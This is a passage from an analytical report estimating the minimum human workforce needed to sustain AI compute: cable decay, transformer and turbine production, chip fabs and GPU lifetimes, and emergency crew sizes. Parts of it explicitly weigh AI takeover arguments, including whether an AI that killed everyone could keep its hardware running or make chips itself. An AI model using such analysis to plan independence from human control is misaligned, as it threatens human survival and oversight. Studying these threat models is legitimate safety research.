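CCRC's *The Role of Governments in Subsea Cable Repair* (2026), from an Australian government center, distinguishes slow repair from having no ship available at all. If repairs stopped completely, the share of subsea cables still working after *t* years would be roughly

```
share working = e^(−f × t)
```

where *f* is the number of disabling faults per cable per year. Dividing 200 faults by 570 cables gives 0.35. That would be the right value if every fault disabled a cable, but many shunt faults don't. Engineers can often adjust the power supply from the two shores so that the repeaters on both sides of the leak keep running.

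| Assumption | Disabling faults per cable per year | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fault disables a cable | 0.35 | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| Half of faults disable a cable | 0.175 | 84% | 42% | 17% |
| Half do, and fishing and shipping stop | 0.044 | 96% | 80% | 65% |

The last row removes 75% of faults, the middle of ICPC's range for the share caused by human accidents. All three rows assume that faults strike cables at random, that they don't become more common as cables age, and that the stations on shore keep their power and staff.

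Some of these assumptions make the decline look too fast. A few problem cables have many of the faults, so they would fail early and the others would last longer than average. Other assumptions make the decline look too slow. A cable that survives one shunt fault might not survive a second, which can cut power to the repeaters between the two leaks. Manufacturers design cables to last at least 25 years, and a third of the world's cable length is already over 20 years old.

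One disaster can also break many cables at once. The 2011 earthquake off Japan severed seven of the country's 12 transpacific cables, and the ship *Ocean Link* worked on the repairs for 154 days, according to Newser's *The Internet as We Know It Depends on 22 Ships*.

If humanity died suddenly, cable faults might increase before they fell. ICPC attributes about 60 faults a year to dragged anchors, and uncrewed ships at anchor would drag theirs in storms. If people survived and only the cable repair crews were missing, fishing would continue and the first two rows would be more realistic.

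Roughly 20 cables cross the North Atlantic. On the middle assumption, about eight would still work after five years and three or four after ten. Fault rates per kilometer give a lower estimate. On Constable and colleagues' regional figures, a 6,600 km cable with half its length on each side of the North Atlantic would have 0.6 faults a year, which leaves four or five working cables after five years and one after ten. This is probably too pessimistic, because most faults happen near shore, so a long cable doesn't have many more faults than a short one.

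A new subsea cable can carry hundreds of terabits per second, so one surviving cable could be enough for AI systems that no longer served billions of people. Land links would probably fail sooner. At three cuts per 1,000 miles a year, a 500-mile route has a 22% chance of lasting a year without repairs. With two separate routes, the chance that at least one survived would be 40%. If digging causes 60% of cuts, stopping it would raise that chance to 80%, provided the amplifiers still had power.

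### Satellite links

Satellites can replace fiber for some tasks. In low-orbit networks such as Starlink, a dish sends data to a satellite, which relays it to a gateway station connected to fiber. Newer satellites can also send data to each other by laser, so two sites with dishes can communicate even if the fiber between them is broken. The dishes and gateways need power and occasional repairs, and staff or software in a control center must steer the satellites to avoid collisions.

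Satellite networks also need a constant supply of new satellites. If a network has 10,000 satellites that last five years, its operator has to launch 2,000 a year. At 25 per rocket, that takes 80 launches a year, and thousands of people build the satellites and rockets. If launches stopped, coverage would thin out over several years.

Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator and typically last about 15 years. A few operators can look after one for most of that time, but it has far less capacity than a modern cable. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and back down, so someone steering a robot through the satellite would see the result of each movement at least half a second late. That delay matters little for opening a dam's gates, but it makes delicate repairs much harder.

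## Making transformers, switchgear, turbines and cooling equipment

Repair crews can replace broken equipment only while somebody makes new units or has old ones in storage. The hardest item to replace quickly is the large power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity as it moves from a power plant through the transmission grid to a data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (2020) applies the term to units rated above 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), enough to carry roughly 100 MW. They weigh up to 400 tons and last 30 to 40 years on average.

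### How a factory builds a large transformer

Engineers design most large transformers for a particular site. The core consists of thousands of sheets of *electrical steel*, each about a quarter of a millimeter thick. Steel mills align the steel's crystals to reduce the energy lost each time the magnetic field reverses. Machines cut the sheets, and workers stack them with overlapping joints.

Winding the coils takes more handwork than any other step in making a transformer. A worker guides paper-wrapped copper around a slowly turning cylinder, inserts spacers that leave channels for oil, and crosses the strands at set points so that they share the current evenly. One large winding can take weeks. A nick in the paper may go unnoticed for years and then cause a short circuit that destroys the transformer.

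Assemblers lower the windings over the core and connect them to the bushings, the insulated parts that carry current through the wall of the welded steel tank. The paper insulation works poorly when damp, so the assembly spends several days in a vacuum oven. It shrinks as it dries, so workers tighten the clamps before sealing it in the tank. Pumps then fill the tank with tens of thousands of liters of oil.

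Test engineers apply voltages well above normal to the transformer, including pulses that imitate lightning, and look for tiny discharges inside the insulation. If it fails, the factory may have to take it apart and rewind it. If it passes, workers drain the oil and remove the bushings so it can travel by ship, truck or special rail car. A crew at the site then spends several weeks reassembling, refilling and retesting it.

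The Bureau of Industry and Security found that transformer makers were short of winders, welders, testers, field technicians and design engineers. Cutting, drying and oil filling depend more on machinery. AI systems could plausibly do much of the design work, but winding is harder to automate as long as every order is different.

### People per transformer

Few makers publish both their headcount and their output. Surrett, in *South Korean manufacturer announces $50M expansion at former Mitsubishi plant*, reports that Hyosung HICO's Memphis factory had 400 employees when it announced plans to double capacity by adding just over 100 more. Citizen Portal, which summarizes public meetings, reports a speech that appears to be about the same factory and gives its output as 130 transformers a year, rising to 250 by 2027. That is about three person-years per transformer now and two after the expansion.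 The factory makes transformers of various sizes, and these figures exclude the people who produce its steel, copper and parts.

A second estimate of the labor needed to make a large transformer comes from its price. US factories made 137 of them in 2019 and sold them for $234 million, or about $1.7 million each. Labor averaged 36% of costs at the companies in the Bureau's survey, though individual answers ranged from 1% to 83%. If 36% of the price goes to labor at $100,000 per person-year, each transformer takes about six person-years in the factory. If 60% of the price goes to pay across the whole supply chain, including steel mills and copper mines, the total is about ten person-years.

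Labor estimates based on current prices would be too high. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled as demand outgrew capacity.

### Why buyers wait for years

In 2010, US factories delivered large transformers 5 to 12 months after the order, according to Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, the council that advises the US president on infrastructure. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* puts the wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 for the units that connect power plants to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine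 USA reported that buyers of high-capacity units were waiting up to four years.

Most of this time is spent waiting in a queue, since the 2010 figures show that a factory with free capacity can deliver within a year. If most other customers disappeared and the factories survived, a data center could get a replacement much sooner.

The transformer shortage stems partly from demand, which rose 274% between 2019 and 2025 for the units that connect power plants to the grid. Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* forecast that US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short in 2025 and attributed the gap to shortages of steel and factory workers. Power Magazine emphasizes electrical steel and copper, while the U.S. Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* lists the difficulty of rebuilding the workforce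 as one cause.

US manufacturers told NIAC that a lack of workers was one of the largest obstacles to expansion. But they had also complained about hiring in 2020, when US makers of large transformers were using less than 40% of their capacity and cheap imports limited their output more than labor did. Some manufacturers were also wary of expanding because they had done so during the housing boom of 2004–2007 and suffered in the crash that followed.

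The Memphis expansion is supposed to nearly double transformer output with about 25% more workers, which suggests that buildings and machines now matter more than headcount. Likewise, T&D World's *Hitachi Energy Pumping $100M+ Into Tennessee Plant Expansion* (2025) describes a $106 million investment in a bushings factory that will add only 100 jobs.

New factories take years to open. The North Carolina Department of Commerce (2024) announced Siemens Energy's first US power transformer factory in February 2024, with 559 jobs, including engineers in another county. The company planned to start production by early 2027, according to Stanly County Journal's *Siemens to expand Charlotte facility for U.S. transformer production* (2025). So skilled labor is probably the main limit on adding a shift at an existing factory, while buildings, cranes and test equipment limit larger increases.

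Standard designs could ease both limits. One large manufacturer told NIAC that more standardization could raise output at its existing plants by "a significant factor".

### Switchgear, turbines and cooling equipment

These service lives are typical figures for well-maintained equipment:

| Equipment | Main makers | Life | What wears out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, Hyosung, HD Hyundai | 30 to 40 years | Bushings, voltage-adjusting switches, paper insulation |
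| Switchgear and circuit breakers | ABB, Eaton, Schneider Electric, Siemens | 30 to 40 years | Grease, springs, seals, control electronics |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, Mitsubishi Power, Siemens Energy | 25 to 30 years | Hot-section blades, after about 3 years of constant use |
| Chillers | Carrier, Daikin, Johnson Controls, Trane | 20 to 25 years | Bearings, seals, control boards |
| Pumps | Grundfos, Wilo, Xylem | 10 to 20 years | Shaft seals and bearings, often within 5 years |
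| Cooling distribution units | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, nVent, CoolIT | Perhaps 10 to 15 years | Pumps, filters, sensors |

Switchgear is the set of cabinets and breakers that cuts off a faulty circuit. US switchgear factories employ roughly 40,000 people, who do much of the assembly and wiring by hand. An electrician could learn many of these jobs fairly quickly. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for switchgear at 44 weeks in mid-2025, about a third of the wait for a power transformer.

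Making gas turbines requires scarcer skills. The blades just behind the burners work in gas hotter than their melting point, so air has to flow through narrow channels inside them to cool them. Foundries cast the most demanding blades as single crystals of nickel alloy, and other workers drill cooling holes and add a ceramic coating. Two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, make a large share of these castings and also supply jet engine makers. US factories that make turbines and their generators employ roughly 20,000 people, not counting most of the foundry workers.

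A turbine based on a jet engine typically needs new or repaired hot-section parts after about 25,000 hours. A 1 GW data center with 29 such turbines running all year would need about ten rebuilds a year. Operators could make the parts last longer by running the turbines at a lower temperature, but this would also reduce their output.

A turbine maker can stop production at one site and resume years later. The City of Charlotte's *Siemens Energy Expands Operations in Charlotte, Creating More Jobs* says the company will make gas turbines there again after a six-year pause. Siemens Energy kept other turbine factories open during the pause, so the restart doesn't depend on people who haven't done the work for six years.

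Cooling equipment has far more potential makers. US factories that make heating, cooling and refrigeration equipment employ roughly 130,000 people. They mostly supply homes, shops and offices, but many of them could make parts for data centers. The cooling distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that moves heat from the liquid cooling the chips to the building's water, is more specialized. Few of the units in AI data halls are old enough to show how long they will last.

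### Few makers per year, but whole factories

The replacement term in the headcount formula, *n* × *h/L*, is small for equipment that lasts for decades. Suppose a 1 GW data center depends on ten large transformers, six on site and four at power plants. If each takes ten person-years to build and lasts 35 years, replacing them takes about three people working full-time.

The next table applies the same method to other equipment. It assumes that equipment worth $1 million before the shortage took six person-years to make, including the labor to produce its materials. The prices are rough.

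| Equipment for 1 GW | Assumed price | Life | Makers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | $17 million | 35 years | 3 |
| Smaller transformers, switchgear and breakers | $1 billion | 30 years | 200 |
| Backup generators and batteries | $1.3 billion | 20 years | 390 |
| Cooling equipment | $1 billion | 20 years | 300 |
| On-site gas turbines | $600 million | 25 years | 144 |
| Hot-section parts for the turbines | $50 million | 3 years | 100 |

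A set of hot-section parts costs a twelfth as much as the turbines, but it wears out so quickly that making replacements takes about 70% as many workers as making replacement turbines. Without the turbines, the total is about 890 people per gigawatt, or 27,000 for the 30 GW compute base, which is close to the highest estimate for data center staff. The true figure could be half or double this, and would be higher still if the factories were in low-wage countries, where each dollar buys more labor. Most AI data centers are new, so they would need few of these replacements in the next ten years.

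A factory's workforce can't shrink in proportion to such small orders. The 30 GW would depend on about 300 large transformers and need about nine new ones a year. At three person-years per transformer, the Memphis factory would need 27 people to build them. But it would need designers, core stackers, winders, assemblers, welders, oven operators, testers, crane drivers and mechanics. It would also need a few people in each job to cover for illness and work on two transformers at once, so the minimum is probably nearer 50.

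The mismatch is much worse at the steel mill. If each core takes 100 tonnes of steel, nine cores a year take 900 tonnes. A mill that rolls 200,000 tonnes a year makes that much in less than two days, and it can't run with half a percent of its staff. The United States had only one producer of this steel in 2020. Local officials told the Bureau of Industry and Security that closing its two plants would eliminate about 1,500 jobs, though a transformer maker objected that one plant also worked on other steels.

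Makers could avoid the problem by producing in bursts. At 130 a year, the Memphis factory could replace all 300 transformers in a little over two years, and the mill could roll the steel for them in two months. Both could then close for decades if someone preserved the machines and could train a new crew.

The minimum workforce would also need access to the factories. Imports were likely to supply 80% of US power transformers in 2025, according to T&D World's *Report Warns of Worsening Transformer Shortages Amid Rising U.S. Power Demand*. A workforce confined to the United States would have to expand domestic factories or rely on spares.

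### Spares and salvage

How long existing equipment could substitute for new production depends mainly on how many other people still need it. If utilities keep one spare large transformer for every 50 in service, and 1% fail each year, the spares last two years. If most other users disappeared, nearly everything they left behind would become a spare. These are rough estimates:

| Equipment | Stocks last, if demand stays the same | Stocks last, if most other users are gone |
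|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 1 to 3 years | Several decades |
| Switchgear and breakers | 1 to 2 years | 20 to 40 years |
| Chillers and pumps | Months to a year | 10 to 20 years |
| Turbine hot-section parts | About a year | 10 to 20 years |

US buyers took 750 large transformers in 2019. If they had bought that many every year for 35 years, about 26,000 would be in service, nearly 90 times as many as the 30 GW needs. Age and condition would matter more than number. The average large transformer in the United States was about 38 years old in 2020, according to NIAC. Heat slowly makes the paper insulation brittle, so a lightly loaded transformer, which runs cooler, can last well beyond its normal life. A transformer that nobody keeps dry may be useless after a few years.

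A salvaged transformer's input and output voltages must also be within about 10% of what its new site needs, because its adjusting switch usually can't correct a larger difference. If it shares the load with another transformer, their electrical characteristics must match too. The US grid has 60 to 80 million distribution transformers, according to Utility Dive, but most are far too small for a data hall. It would take 60 ordinary 50 kVA pole-mounted units to equal the capacity of one 3 MVA transformer, and their voltages might still be wrong.

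Moving a large transformer takes a heavy-haul crew, special vehicles and bridges that can bear the weight. Designing spares for quick moves makes this much easier. In a 2012 trial, crews hauled three of these spares from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in under six days. NIAC recommends a national reserve of the most common types. The government would fill it by buying transformers when factories were short of orders.

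Pumps and motors are easier to replace than breakers because many have standard sizes and pipe connections. A mechanic can also install an oversized pump and run it more slowly. Many breakers fit only the cabinet they were made for. Rubber seals and electronic parts age even in storage, so a warehouse of unused chillers would provide replacements for less time than the number of machines suggests.

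Turbine blades usually fit only one model, but retired aircraft are a large source of parts for some turbines. The American company ProEnergy rebuilds the cores of used Boeing 747 engines into 48 MW power turbines, some for data centers. This avoids casting and machining many new parts, but skilled mechanics still have to inspect the old blades for cracks and find replacements for the damaged ones.

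## Making replacement chips and servers

Replacing AI chips probably takes more labor than replacing all the other equipment in a data center. Chips wear out or go out of use sooner than transformers do, thousands of companies contribute to making each one, and a few production steps depend on a single firm.

### From quartz to a server rack

Furnaces heat quartz with carbon to make crude silicon. Chemical plants turn the silicon into a gas, purify it and deposit it as *polysilicon*, which has fewer than about one foreign atom per billion. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon in a crucible of very pure quartz, much of it from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and slowly pull out a single crystal. They slice the crystal into wafers 300 millimeters wide and polish them.

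A chip factory, or *fab*, builds transistors and wiring on each wafer in layers. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner projects a pattern onto the resist. Developing the resist exposes parts of the film, and an etching machine removes those parts. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and takes about three months to finish.

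Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, which can weigh 165 tons. Inside each one, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The hot tin gives off the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus it on the wafer.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI processors. Separate fabs make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of thin memory chips. This memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI, and nearly all of it comes from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does most of the *advanced packaging*, which joins the processor to its memory. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) notes that contractors such as ASE and Amkor can do some of the packaging too. Companies such as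 Ibiden make the layered carriers that connect the package to a circuit board. Foxconn, Quanta and other assemblers build the boards into servers and the servers into racks.

### The companies and their headcounts

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025 and 91,353 two months later. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a filing for a US share offering, reports 47,639 full-time employees in March 2026, three-quarters of them in South Korea. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports more than 44,000 employees.

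Samsung's chip workers are harder to count because the company also makes phones and televisions. It employs over 260,000 people in total (Fortune, 2026). Its largest union had 74,750 members in spring 2026, about 15,000 of them in consumer electronics, according to Lokmat Times' *Samsung Union in Korea splits as more than 2,500 non-chip workers exit*. That leaves roughly 60,000 in chips, a minimum because some chip workers don't belong to the union.

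The other figures in this table are approximate:

| Step | Company | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | SUMCO | 10,000 |
| EUV scanners | ASML | 44,000 |
| Mirrors for the scanners | Zeiss, chip equipment division | 8,000 |
| Lasers for the scanners | Trumpf, whole company | 18,000 |
| Deposition and etching machines | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | 75,000 |
| Processors and packaging | TSMC | 91,000 |
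| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 161,000 |
| Contract packaging | ASE, Amkor | 130,000 |
| Chip carriers | Ibiden | 11,000 |
| Servers and racks | Foxconn, whole company | over 600,000 |

Excluding Foxconn, these companies employ about 550,000 people. The total leaves out many suppliers but includes many people who have little to do with AI. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025.

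TSMC lists five main suppliers for each of five groups of materials, including wafers, gases and chemicals, so losing one supplier would probably not stop production. But only ASML supplies EUV scanners, and it depends on 5,100 suppliers itself.

### What people do in an automated fab

In a modern fab, vehicles on ceiling tracks move wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software routes each box to its next stop. Few people carry wafers, but TSMC still employs about 25,000 technicians and 45,000 professionals, most of them probably engineers.

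*Equipment engineers* and technicians replace worn parts on the machines, clean the chambers where chemicals react, rebuild vacuum pumps and test each machine before it returns to production. *Process engineers* look for the causes of defects and adjust settings such as temperature and gas flow. Much of their work is analysis at a screen, which AI systems could plausibly take over.

The companies that make the machines also station engineers at or near the fabs to handle faults that the fabs' own staff can't fix. These engineers have access to the maker's software and parts. ASML reuses 90% of the parts that fabs and its own factories send back, so a fab that never bought another scanner would still need ASML's workshops. ASML reports that its field engineers use AI to diagnose machines and plan maintenance, but it still expects to need more of them. According to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700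 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026), ASML's planned job cuts fall on leadership and engineering roles, while customer support and manufacturing keep growing.

A fab also needs facilities staff to run the systems that purify water, supply toxic and flammable gases, filter the air and treat the waste. Somebody has to be on duty at all hours, because a failure in these systems can stop the whole fab at once and some of the gases can kill people.

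The most direct evidence that a fab can run with few people inside comes from TSMC. Zafar's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* relays a Taiwanese newspaper's account of a 2021 talk by a TSMC executive, who said that only equipment engineers had to be present during the pandemic and that others could oversee production from elsewhere in Taiwan or from the United States. Each plant had 2,000 to 5,000 machines, and AI handled all production and machine adjustments for the company's newest process at the time.

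This account is secondhand and probably simplified, since a fab also needs people to look after its gas and water. It also describes where people worked, and the engineers at home were still working. Many people probably had to be on site. If a fab has 3,000 machines and each needs eight person-hours of hands-on work a week, that takes 24,000 hours a week, or about 680 people working 35.2 hours each.

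TSMC's hiring since then is consistent with automation replacing some kinds of work and not others. In 2025, its number of technicians grew by only 2% and its number of professionals by 10%, while revenue grew by 32%. TSMC presumably hired some of the new professionals for research or new fabs, so the minimum workforce for existing production may not have grown.

### The share of advanced chips that goes to AI

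Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. Most of the rest goes into phones and computers.

AI's share of all advanced chips is lower because phone makers take most of the early output of TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process. Many AI chips still come from the older 4- and 5-nanometer lines. If AI takes half the output of those lines and almost none at 2 nanometers, its share of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2026 is probably 40–50%.

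By a rough estimate, AI chips used about a quarter of the wafers that TSMC made on its advanced lines in 2025. This assumes that 8 million of the 20 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count shipped that year, and that each wafer yielded ten chips. Those 8 million chips would have taken 800,000 wafers, out of perhaps 3 million.

The figure of ten chips per wafer comes from another estimate by Chiam and colleagues, that moving 109,000 phone wafers to AI would produce about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips (6 per wafer) or 1.5 million of Google's TPUs (14 per wafer). About 60 of the largest possible processors fit on a wafer, and many AI chips contain two, so a wafer without defects could supply about 30 of these chips. The estimates may be lower because they account for the other chips that each server needs.

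If people stopped buying phones, existing fabs could make far more AI chips than they do now. TSMC expects to run its 3-nanometer lines beyond their official capacity in late 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues, and it can't expand quickly because it lacks cleanroom space. A workforce that only had to replace failed chips wouldn't need to run the lines beyond capacity or add cleanroom space.

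### How long an AI chip lasts

Published lifetimes for AI chips range from about four years to several decades, partly because they measure different things. In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of most servers over up to six years in their accounts, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened this period from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the fast pace of AI development. These periods are forecasts of how long a server will be worth running, and a longer one also raises a company's reported profit.

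AI Impacts, a research group, puts the lifetime of GPUs at five to seven years and argues that an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its hardware. That range is close to the periods over which companies depreciate GPUs, so it may reflect when owners replace chips more than when chips fail.

In online debates about AI takeover, some people reply that GPUs can last for decades, since an AI with no other supply would keep them clean and cool. The physics partly supports this. Several kinds of wear inside a chip speed up with heat, and engineers often estimate the effect with

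```
life when cool / life when hot = e^((E/k) × (1/T_cool − 1/T_hot))
```

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is an energy that depends on the type of wear. For a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, lowering a chip from 80°C to 50°C makes it last about 8.5 times as long. A wear process that would destroy the chip in ten years would then take 85.

Other parts of the server may fail first. Solder joints crack as they warm and cool, fans and pumps wear out, and moisture corrodes the boards. Oak Ridge National Laboratory replaced about half of the 18,688 GPUs in its Titan supercomputer over seven years of use, mainly because a tiny resistor on the boards corroded. A technician with the right part and a soldering station could fix such a fault without a new chip, but repairs inside a modern chip package are much harder.

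Chips in storage avoid wear from heat and current, and some distributors keep them for decades to supply makers of aircraft and weapons. They have to be kept dry, and some parts around the chip still age. For example, flash memory that holds a board's startup software can slowly lose its data.

The 5% annual repair rate assumed for data centers suggests a middle value for chip lifetime. If every repair needed a new chip, and the rate didn't rise with age, the average chip would last 20 years. No large group of modern AI chips has run long enough to test this. These chips draw far more power than Titan's GPUs did, and their stacked memory adds more points of failure, so 20 years is optimistic for chips in constant use.

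### Replacing a fixed stock

With 20 million chips in service and their ages evenly spread, 4 million must be replaced each year if chips last five years, or 1 million if they last 20. At ten chips per wafer, that takes 400,000 or 100,000 processor wafers a year.

Memory takes more wafers than processors do. An AI chip with eight stacks of 12 memory layers uses 96 memory chips. If a wafer yields 320 working memory chips, each AI chip needs 0.3 of a memory wafer. Chiam and colleagues find that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same capacity. A minimum workforce could save labor by using ordinary memory, but the AI chips would run more slowly.

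The labor can be estimated from cost. Suppose an AI chip and its share of the server and network cost $10,000 to make, leaving out profits at every stage. At the rate used for cooling and electrical equipment, six person-years per $1 million, making them takes 0.06 person-years. If 20 million chips each last five years, the replacement term in the headcount formula is 20 million × 0.06 / 5, or 240,000 people.

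| Needed each year | 5-year life | 20-year life |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | 4 million | 1 million |
| Processor wafers | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Memory wafers | 1.2 million | 300,000 |
| Workers, in proportion to output | 240,000 | 60,000 |

The worker figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They also assume that each failed chip gets one replacement. If one new chip did the work of four old ones and chips lasted five years, the data centers would need only 1 million new chips a year. Even the lower figure of 60,000 workers is more than twice the 27,000 people needed to replace the data centers' cooling, electrical and backup equipment.

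Replacement work would be light at first because the equipment is young, but a fab can't sit idle as easily as a transformer factory. Its machines drift out of adjustment, seals leak and chemicals spoil. Samsung's fab in Austin lost power during the Texas freeze of February 2021 and took about six weeks to return to normal production, even with its full staff and suppliers at work.

The workforce also can't shrink in proportion to output. These are guesses at the smallest crews that could keep one version of each step running:

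| Step | People |
|---|---|
| One advanced processor fab | 4,000 |
| Memory fabs | 6,000 |
| Packaging and testing | 4,000 |
| Service, parts and a few new machines for the fabs | 15,000 |
| Wafers, chemicals, gases and chip carriers | 10,000 |
| Boards, servers and network equipment | 15,000 |

The guesses add up to 54,000 people, close to the proportional figure for a 20-year life. If they are about right, making chips last 20 years instead of five would cut the workforce by roughly three-quarters, but extending their life to 40 years would cut it almost no further. The guess for the fab machine crew is the least certain, because nobody knows how many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers a small production line could do without.

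### Simpler ways to make chips

Some people in the same online debates argue that today's supply chain is so complex only because companies want cheap chips. In their view, an AI with plenty of time could use *electron-beam lithography*, which draws the pattern directly on the wafer with a narrow beam of electrons. Laboratories have used it for decades. The machines can draw finer lines than an EUV scanner, need no patterned masks, and are much easier to build. They are slow, but the AI could fill square kilometers of warehouses with them.

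The time a single beam needs for one layer is

```
time = charge needed per area × area drawn / beam current
```

A typical resist needs about 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter. If the pattern covers half of a wafer, or 350 square centimeters, and the electron beam carries 10 nanoamps, exposing one layer takes 3.5 million seconds, or 40 days. An EUV scanner does it in less than half a minute. A stronger beam would be faster but would blur the pattern, because electrons repel each other.

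If 20 layers need this precision and ordinary scanners do the rest, each wafer occupies a beam machine for about 810 days. Making 100,000 wafers a year, enough if chips last 20 years, would take about 222,000 machines. At 10 square meters and 5 kilowatts each, they would cover more than 2 square kilometers and draw 1.1 GW, as much as a very large data center.

The machines would also need many workers. If one technician could maintain 20 machines, 222,000 machines would need 11,000 technicians, nearly three times the assumed staff of a whole processor fab. If each machine took five person-years to build and lasted 15 years, replacing worn-out machines would take another 74,000 workers. The supply chain would have fewer specialized companies but a larger workforce. The proposal works better for an AI with many capable robots than for one that depends on a few human workers, and its supporters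 mostly have robots in mind.

Machines with many beams are a possible compromise. Chip companies already use them to draw the masks for ordinary lithography. One with about 260,000 beams and a total current of 1 microamp could finish a layer in ten hours, so about 2,200 of them would be enough. But these machines are complex, and the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication makes most of them. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing a similar machine to draw on wafers and went bankrupt in 2018.

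With the scanner replaced, the fab would also still need most of its supply chain, including pure wafers, resists, gases, vacuum pumps and machines for etching and deposition. Hsiao writes in *Can Elon Musk's Terafab turn chip independence into reality* that Musk's planned Texas site, which would produce and package both processors and memory, would still depend on ASML and on outside suppliers of wafers and chemicals. It would also need experienced engineers working around the clock, and Hsiao notes that fabs build up their expertise through years of high-volume production.

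An easier way to shorten the chain is to accept older chips. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, without EUV scanners. The A100 does about a third as much computing as the later H100 and about 55% as much per watt, so matching a stock of H100s would take about three times as many chips and nearly twice the electricity. Older scanners are simpler to maintain, and Nikon makes them as well as ASML. Huawei's AI chips, which by Epoch AI's count were about 6% of those sold in 2025, also come largely from a separate manufacturing chain without EUV. That chain still uses many imported machines, including older ones from ASML, and its main chipmaker, SMIC, employs roughly 20,000 people.

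## How far crews were cut in the pandemic and in strikes

Normal rosters show how many people companies choose to employ, which may be more than the machines need. Companies rarely try running with fewer, but the pandemic and several labor disputes made them do so or prepare to. Managers and contractors usually take over the jobs in a strike or a *lockout*, where the employer bars union members from work during a contract dispute.

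| Case | Usual workforce | Emergency crew | Duration | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York grid control rooms, 2020 | Unknown | 37 | 8 weeks | Normal service at unusually low demand |
| Con Edison, New York, 2012 | 8,000 to 8,500 union members | About 5,000 | 26 days | Normal service, with many projects stopped |
| ExxonMobil refinery, Beaumont, 2021–22 | 650 union members | Unknown | 10 months | Full capacity, according to the company |
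| BP refinery, Whiting, 2026 | 800 union members | Unknown | Over 7 months | BP expected no effect |

### Living at the control center

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the high-voltage grid for a state of nearly 20 million people. In March 2020, it isolated 37 volunteers at two control centers near Albany, about 15 miles apart. NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020) lists them as 31 operators, two managers, two maintenance workers and two café staff. They slept in camping trailers. The day shift worked at one site and the night shift at the other, so that an infection in one group would not reach the other. The arrangement lasted eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026).

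Seven operators worked each 12-hour shift. Filling seven posts takes 1,176 hours a week, or about 38 hours for each of the 31 operators if they shared the work equally. NYISO therefore had 4.4 operators per post, slightly more than the 4.2 that 40-hour weeks require. It could have filled the same posts with 14 people on 84-hour weeks. The episode is good evidence that a control room can run with its crew cut off from home, but it shows little about how small the crew could be.

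The 37 people also had a lot of help. NYISO's other employees kept working, mostly from home, as TSMC's engineers did when they ran fabs remotely. Albany Medical Center tested the volunteers before they moved in. The volunteers ate frozen pot pies for the first few days, until fresh food deliveries began, and one operator's wife brought heaters. About half of the operators had served in the Navy, so they were used to living where they worked.

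Demand was low because many businesses had closed. It peaked at around 15,000 MW, and one shift supervisor had never seen such low loads during the day. This made shifts quieter, although the operators had to spend more time keeping the voltage from rising too high.

PJM also asked its operators to quarantine at home between shifts and prepared to house them on site if necessary, according to E&E News. The city utility in Tallahassee, Florida, rotated 44 employees weekly, with about half living at work and half at home. Relay (2020), a utility magazine, reports that about 14 of them ran the control center and the rest operated two power plants.

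If those on site in Tallahassee worked 12 hours a day, about 11 people were on duty at any time for the city's control center and both plants. That count leaves out mechanics and line crews. Operators would have averaged 42 hours a week, which is close to normal, because a week off followed each 84-hour week.

### Longer weeks and postponed work

US nuclear plants prepared for staff shortages by asking permission to have staff work longer hours. Federal rules normally limit a worker to 72 hours in any seven days, according to Utility Dive, and one option under the rules caps the average at 54 hours a week. In a March 2020 letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offered temporary exemptions that allowed 86 hours in a week and 12-hour shifts for up to 14 days in a row.

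The letter also required at least six days off in every 30. Working the other 24 days in 12-hour shifts averages 67 hours a week, so keeping one post filled around the clock would take 2.5 people, compared with 3.1 at 54 hours a week. The four licensed operators required on each shift at a single reactor would need a pool of 10 people instead of 12 or 13. Even in an emergency, the regulator was prepared to let plants cut this pool by only about a fifth.

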